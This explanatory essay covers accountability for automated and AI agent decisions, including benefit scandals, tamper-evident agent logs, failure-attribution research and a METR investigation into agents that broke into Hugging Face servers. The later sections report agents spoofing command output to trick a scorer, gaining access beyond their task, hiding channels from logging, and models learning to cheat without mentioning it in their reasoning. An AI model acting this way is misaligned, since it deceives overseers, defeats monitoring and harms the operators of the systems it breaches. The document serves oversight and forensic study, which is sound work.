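The Dutch scandal involved both more machine learning and more human decisions. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. A non-Dutch nationality could raise the score. An official checked the applications with the highest scores but wasn't told why they had scored high (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021).

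Other harm came from people working without the model. Anti-fraud teams stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they had used the same childcare agency. Officials also demanded that parents repay a full year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, which left some families owing tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

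In 2017 an internal legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote that the tax authority had acted wrongly towards a group of about 300 families and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on the memo. The national ombudsman publicly reached similar conclusions that year. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021, but Mark Rutte stayed on as prime minister and formed a new government a year later. The data protection authority fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for its use of nationality data, and prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation.

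The automated part of the system failed because its scores penalised foreigners and came without reasons, but the legislature, the tax authority and the courts turned a suspicion into a ruinous debt. Unlike Robodebt, this system had an official check the highest-scoring applications, but the official could do little to correct a score without knowing the reasons for it.

### Bureaucracies without AI

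Defenders of AI can fairly reply that organisations have always been able to obscure who is to blame. New Statesman's *The end of accountability* (2024) retells one of Davies' examples, in which the Dutch airline KLM, with no computer giving the order, destroyed 440 squirrels because they had arrived without the right papers. Davies also considers the financial market an excellent accountability sink, since politicians can say the bond market forced an unpopular choice on them. Delegating dirty work also appealed to people before machines could do it. In an experiment by John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber, people who could choose someone to share money on their behalf tended to pick whoever would give away least.

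This reply is right that AI did not create the problem, and an AI system can be more consistent than 20 caseworkers and easier to test. But a human bureaucracy needs many people to cooperate, and some of them object. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people refused to cheat far more often than the models did. If an unfair policy needs 500 officials to carry it out, any of them could refuse, warn a superior or talk to a journalist, whereas an AI agent might carry it out overnight.

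This protection is limited. In both scandals, staff saw problems and the work continued. According to Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme*, many people recognised Robodebt's flaws but didn't challenge what the system produced. Reluctant staff slow a bad policy down, which helps if it gives someone time to stop it, but they don't reliably stop it themselves.

### Remedies inside an organisation

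An organisation can start by recording each time somebody overrides the system. This would not have helped with Robodebt's debt calculations, because officials had no decision to override. Where people do review decisions, the record is most useful when compared with the results of appeals. Suppose staff at the benefits office overrule 5 of the agent's 6,000 decisions to stop a payment, while 200 tenants appeal and 60 win. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the 30% success rate among appeals can't be used as the error rate for all 6,000 decisions. But staff missed at least 60 wrong decisions and apparently caught only five.

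Recording only the overrides could make caseworkers more reluctant to overrule the system, because they would bear the blame alone if they were wrong but could share it if they made the same error by following the system. The log should therefore show who accepted or rejected each recommendation, and caseworkers should give a short reason for either decision when the stakes are high.

Every important decision should also have a named owner who can change it. Everybody knew the names of Robodebt's ministers and department heads, so naming an owner is clearly not enough. The owner also needs to know about failures. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems, time spent serving the public directly for senior officials, and a written decision with reasons whenever a department leaves legal advice in draft. It also proposed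 that former public servants, including department heads, remain open to disciplinary findings, so that they couldn't escape them by resigning. These recommendations fit the failures well, because the people at the top either hadn't asked for bad news or had reason to avoid it.

For the tenant, the best remedy is an appeal to a person who can restart her payments that day. This is practical if few people need it. If the agent stops 100 payments a night and a tenth of the tenants appeal, one official can handle the appeals in five hours, at half an hour each. The Royal Commission likewise wanted a clear path to review, and no debt recovery during a dispute unless the law expressly allows it.

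Appeals have to change the rule as well as the individual decision. Robodebt's victims could go to a tribunal, and according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, numerous decisions rejected income averaging. The government kept using the method on everyone else. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that such decisions reach senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish the significant ones. The council could go further by reopening similar cases and checking a random sample of decisions nobody appealed, since a tenant in crisis may give up without appealing.

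Practice without AI is the least tested of these remedies, though there is a precedent in aviation. In 2013 the American regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because it feared that constant use of the autopilot was eroding their skills. Each month the council's caseworkers could decide 50 claims before seeing the agent's answers, which would keep them in practice and show where they disagree with it. Senior managers could write down their own options before opening the system's, which would also show the chief executive whether any of them had thought of using temporary caseworkers.

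This takes up time that the council bought the agent to save, and the council would probably cut it first when under pressure. It also helps people who already have the skill more than it helps newcomers. Someone who joined after the agent arrived would need months of ordinary casework, with a colleague to explain their mistakes, before 50 claims a month could maintain their skill.

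## Whether an agent's decisions can be reconstructed afterwards

No matter who should be accountable for an AI agent's actions, someone first has to find out what the agent did. If a company and a victim disagree about whether the company took reasonable care, both need evidence of the precautions it took or omitted. A supervisor can defend against unfair blame by showing what was on the screen at the time. Even under strict liability, the victim has to prove whose agent caused the harm. Anyone who thinks nobody is to blame also has to rule out the people who might be.

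A usable record has to contain at least:

- who authorised the agent, and when
- what it was allowed to do, including any limits on money, data and time
- which version of the model ran, with which instructions and tools
- what the agent saw and did at each step
- which other agents it instructed, and what it told them.

Ordinary software logs are often not enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, point out that engineers keep them for debugging, so they don't establish who wrote an entry, in what order the entries arrived or whether any are missing. These gaps rarely matter when an engineer is looking for a bug, but they are a serious problem when two companies dispute who is at fault.

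### How to build the record

Digital signatures identify an agent more reliably than a name in a log, because any program can write any name. Each agent signs its messages with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and a register can link that key to the company that runs the agent.

The agent also needs proof of its authority. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues propose extending the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The user would issue a signed credential that names the agent and limits what it may do. A bank or database could check the credential before accepting an order. If agents can pass on only part of their own authority, every order can be traced back to a person. The signature shows whose key approved the task, but not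 whether that person read what they signed.

Someone can still delete a signed message, so the log has to make tampering visible. A computer can reduce any message to a short fingerprint, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single character. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until one fingerprint (the Merkle root) represents the whole batch. If the council, its supplier and its insurer all keep a copy of the root, none of them can later change a message without the others being able to detect it. To check that one message belongs to a batch of 1,000, they need only about ten other fingerprints. But this protects messages only after the computer has computed the root, and it preserves false entries as well as true ones.

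To find the cause of a harm, an investigator can rerun the work several times with one element changed, as the auditor did with Amina Yusuf's job application. With an agent, the rerun can start from any step in the record if the same model version is still available.

### From a wrong letter back to the manager

Suppose the three agents that stopped the tenant's housing benefit had kept such a record. A rules agent decides each claim, a records agent reads bank statements for it, and a letter agent writes to tenants. Her insurance payout was 2,400. An investigator follows the signed messages backwards:

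1. At 02:14, the letter agent told the tenant that her payments had stopped. Its letter accurately repeats an order from the rules agent.
2. At 02:13, the rules agent gave that order because her income was above the limit. It cited a list from the records agent.
3. At 02:11, the records agent listed "incoming payment, 2,400". The bank statement it had read described the payment as a home insurance claim.
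4. At 02:10, the rules agent had asked the records agent for amounts and dates only, using a template that the supplier wrote.
5. At 18:05 the previous evening, a clerk had started the run under a permission signed by the manager. The permission let the rules agent stop payments but required it to refer any payment of unclear origin to a clerk.

The investigator reruns the claim 20 times without changes, and the payments stop every time. When he adds the description "home insurance claim" to the records agent's list, the payments continue in 19 of 20 reruns. When he instead repeats the manager's condition in the rules agent's instructions just before it decides, the claim goes to a clerk in 18 of 20. Rewording the letter does not change the outcome.

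Either of two changes would probably have prevented the harm, so it would be a mistake to look for a single culprit. The tenant's lawyer can learn from the reruns which two decisions to ask about, but not whether the supplier should have written a better template or the manager should have tested the agents with an unusual payment.

### Finding the agent and the step

Real logs can run to thousands of pages, so researchers have tried using AI to read them. Much of this work builds on *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed tasks in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Du and Chen report that the best results were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*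 (2026) explains that the agent is easier to identify because one agent may act many times, so a guess at the wrong step can still point to the right agent.

The difficulty arose partly because the logs recorded what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that the missing inputs make at least 21% of the Who&When cases impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 failures with full records, including each agent's inputs, settings and exchanges with its tools. They then tested how much the extra information helped.

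| What the AI investigator had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record and the ability to rerun the task | 67% | 33% |

The investigator also knew the correct answer to the failed task. Without that answer, the rate of identifying the right step fell to 26% with the full record and 28% with reruns.

Human experts don't always agree on the cause either. Before they discussed the difficult cases, the experts who labelled these failures scored 0.72 for agreement on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 for agreement on which step did, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels also depend on a judgement about each agent's duties, because Chen and colleagues attribute a failure to a checking agent if it should have caught an earlier mistake.

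Other researchers avoid this problem by planting the error themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failures made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. The cause is known, but the planted error may be unnaturally easy to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in this dataset that give away the planted errors. On another dataset, which mixes planted and natural errors, a simple program that reads one message at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall, but only because it did well on the planted errors, and it did worse than GPT-4.1 on the natural ones.

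Progress on natural failures seems slower. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) reports that every method it compared on Who&When was still markedly worse at finding the step that caused a failure than at finding the agent responsible. An AI that names the wrong step in about two-thirds of cases can still help an engineer, who can test its suggestion and try another, but it shouldn't decide who is liable.

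### What Audita adds

Audita, which Du and Chen proposed in August 2026, combines a signed record with a method for dealing with several causes at once. Each message carries its author's signature, lists the earlier messages it acts on and states the effect it should have. After an accident, the software follows these links backwards and discards any command whose effect never happened. It then reruns the events to check what would have prevented the harm.

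Each remaining cause gets a degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the number of elements an investigator has to change or hold fixed to show that the cause made a difference. If changing one message alone would have prevented the harm, that message gets 1. If two agents each sent an order sufficient to stop the tenant's payments, the investigator would have to remove both orders, so each order gets ½. In the original example, the incomplete list and the missing reminder would each get 1. Unlike the shares in Tibebu and Shemtaga's model, these degrees don't have to add up to 1.

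Audita separately checks whether each participant broke a duty registered in advance. An agent can therefore contribute to a harm without being at fault, or break a rule without affecting the outcome. The participants can include human supervisors, whose failure to order a stop counts as a possible cause.

In the first test, a team of agents solved school maths problems, sometimes with planted errors. The test produced 145 failures, and in 138 of them an agent that made a mistake shared responsibility with an agent that should have corrected it. Du and Chen measured how far each method's verdict was from the true degrees of responsibility, so a perfect score was 0. An ordinary AI judge scored 0.589 and the best rival method scored 0.223. Audita scored 0.159 without seeing the correct answers to the maths problems.

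In the second test, which used more than 1,000 simulated incidents based on 42 real robot accidents, Audita made no errors on the main scenarios. Most worryingly, the AI judges blamed someone in all 300 accidents where nobody was at fault, although their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE". Forged entries caused an innocent participant to be blamed in all 450 trials with an unsigned log, but had no effect when the log was signed.

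These results are less impressive than they look, because the true degrees of responsibility in the maths test come from much the same definition that Audita applies. In another test, changing only the registered duties reversed the finding of fault in 69.8% of cases. Whoever writes the duties therefore strongly influences the verdict, and a supplier shouldn't write its own. Computing time doubles with each additional possible cause, so Audita can handle only about eight causes within a second.

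Nobody has tried Audita on physical robots or commercial systems. When Du and Chen applied a reduced version to the Who&When logs, which can't be rerun, that version identified the right agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for ordinary AI judges. Most of Audita's advantage depends on being able to rerun events.

The full guarantees also require that investigators can repeat a run exactly, that agents communicate only through the recorded channel and that nobody steals a signing key. Companies that rent a model usually can't repeat a run exactly, so they would get statistical evidence instead. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita could no longer trace some of the responsibility, but its results still didn't place blame on the wrong party.

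### The agent's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but Singapore's IMDA notes that a model generates this text in the same way as its other output, so the text doesn't directly trace how the model reached its decision. A court that treated it as a reliable account of why the model acted could be misled. More reliable evidence might require examining the model's internal workings, which would make proof even harder.

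Experiments give mixed evidence on whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In a response later that year, METR used harder hints that a model had to work through before it could use them, and found that the written reasoning almost always showed when the model had used the hint.

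Both findings can be right. A model that scores an applicant lower because of her name does not need to write about the name, but a model planning a break-in over several days probably has to write down some of the plan. This explanation fits Roy and colleagues' 2026 finding that models' hiring decisions often did not match their stated reasons. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about a long task than about a quick judgement, though in either case the absence of a motive from the reasoning proves little.

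The Hugging Face break-in gives the best evidence from outside the laboratory. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) quotes agents that openly discussed faking the record of their actions because they believed an automated scorer would read it. They found a way to appear to run one command while running another. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such fakes, all of which appear to have been small trials.

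Investigators normally trust a log of actions more than an agent's explanation, but here the log was false in places and the agents' reasoning showed why. The agents did not appear to fake that reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their reasoning. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Companies that want to keep this evidence therefore have a reason to avoid training models on their reasoning.

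### What outsiders could establish about Hugging Face

Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI added a larger set containing every transcript that mentioned the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. From this they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any outside investigator could use a check like this to avoid depending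 on the company's choice of documents.

The records were good enough to reconstruct much of the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on one unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent found working Hugging Face passwords on the internet on 10 July, and early the next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers. Another gained control of a server that afternoon. Some agents recognised that this was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part.

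The investigation also corrected the earlier account of the agents' likely motive. They mostly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it, and fewer were mainly looking for answers. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible, which gave agents with those tasks a strong reason to look for ways to cheat. This points to a decision by someone at OpenAI to run the test without first removing the impossible tasks, although they aren't always easy to identify.

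The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. They first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Registered identifiers would have prevented this confusion. The investigators don't know why many agents stopped at once early on 12 July. They can't rule out that there were more sophisticated fakes, or that agents altered the message board after gaining wider access to OpenAI's systems.

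OpenAI's repairs destroyed some evidence. When it replaced the compromised internal service on 6 July, it erased the messages that agents had left there. After the break-in, OpenAI also shut down the research model and restricted access, so investigators couldn't question the model or rerun its decisions. Both measures were sensible for security, but a company should copy the evidence before it cleans up and keep a secure way to test the model.

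Audita's safeguards would not have worked well in this case. The agents invented their own communication channels, and some replaced part of the software that ran their commands. An agent with that much access might also have been able to sign false messages with a valid key. A separate system that the agent can't reach therefore has to record the agent's actions.

### When an AI reads the evidence

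The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported that an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked for a second review, and the agent that did it suggested that the first review might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. METR found no specific evidence that its analysis agents lied, but isn't confident it would have noticed.

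*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a way to measure this problem in software security, and the method could be adapted to investigations. Suppose an AI reader misses 10% of the misconduct planted in ordinary transcripts but 30% of the misconduct by agents that run on its own model. The ratio of the two rates is 3, so the reader is much less independent than it seems. A ratio of 1 would mean that it is no worse at catching misconduct by its own model than by others. Ghanem warns that models from different companies may also miss the same things, because they learn from similar data. Simple search programs and people checking a random sample would probably add more independence than another model would.

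### Who may look at the record

METR and Redwood saw the records because OpenAI let them. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. The period OpenAI chose began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. METR states that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. It also admits that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting decisions, which is a good argument for giving investigators a right of access.

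The Decoder reports that METR wants later investigations to look for the cause of such behaviour in a model's training and to assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work. This work could take weeks or months, and it would bring investigators closer to decisions people made.

The EU AI Act gives regulators a firmer right of access, but only for high-risk systems. These systems must be able to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A regulator can demand access from the provider. A person affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role, but has no general right to the logs. Du and Chen write that the duty to keep records is already in force, but the EU has postponed it along with the other duties for high-risk systems. The Act doesn't require signatures or sealed logs,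 and six months may be too short if a tenant discovers an error a year later.

American efforts rely more on auditors. Illinois' SB 315 provides for independent audits of AI developers, and the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September also envisages outside auditors. An audit can show whether a company follows its safety procedures, but the auditor may never read the transcript of a particular run. After a serious incident, an investigator needs the power to choose which period to examine, demand the original records and interview the people involved, as air accident investigators can. The accord can't provide these powers because nobody can enforce it.

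One reason not to make every record public is that the log of the council's overnight run would contain the bank statements of 2,000 households. The council could store the statements separately and seal only their fingerprints in the log. It could then delete a statement when the law requires, and the fingerprint would still show that a document had existed. But nobody could rerun the claim after that, so the council should keep the statement until the tenant's time to appeal has passed.

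Trade secrecy is a better reason to limit publication than to limit inspection. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from its agents' reasoning in the public report, while the private version contained more than 100. An investigator or a court can likewise see confidential material that competitors can't.

Reading the records probably costs more than storing them. METR's AI analysis used roughly $400,000 worth of credits, which OpenAI provided free, or about $300 per transcript, not counting the investigators' time. Reviewing the tenant's case would be far cheaper because it involves only a few messages. A council with a limited budget could keep full records for every decision to stop a payment and shorter ones for the rest. It should also ask its supplier to keep the old model version available for as long as tenants can appeal. If the supplier refuses, the council should rerun a disputed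 decision as soon as the complaint arrives.
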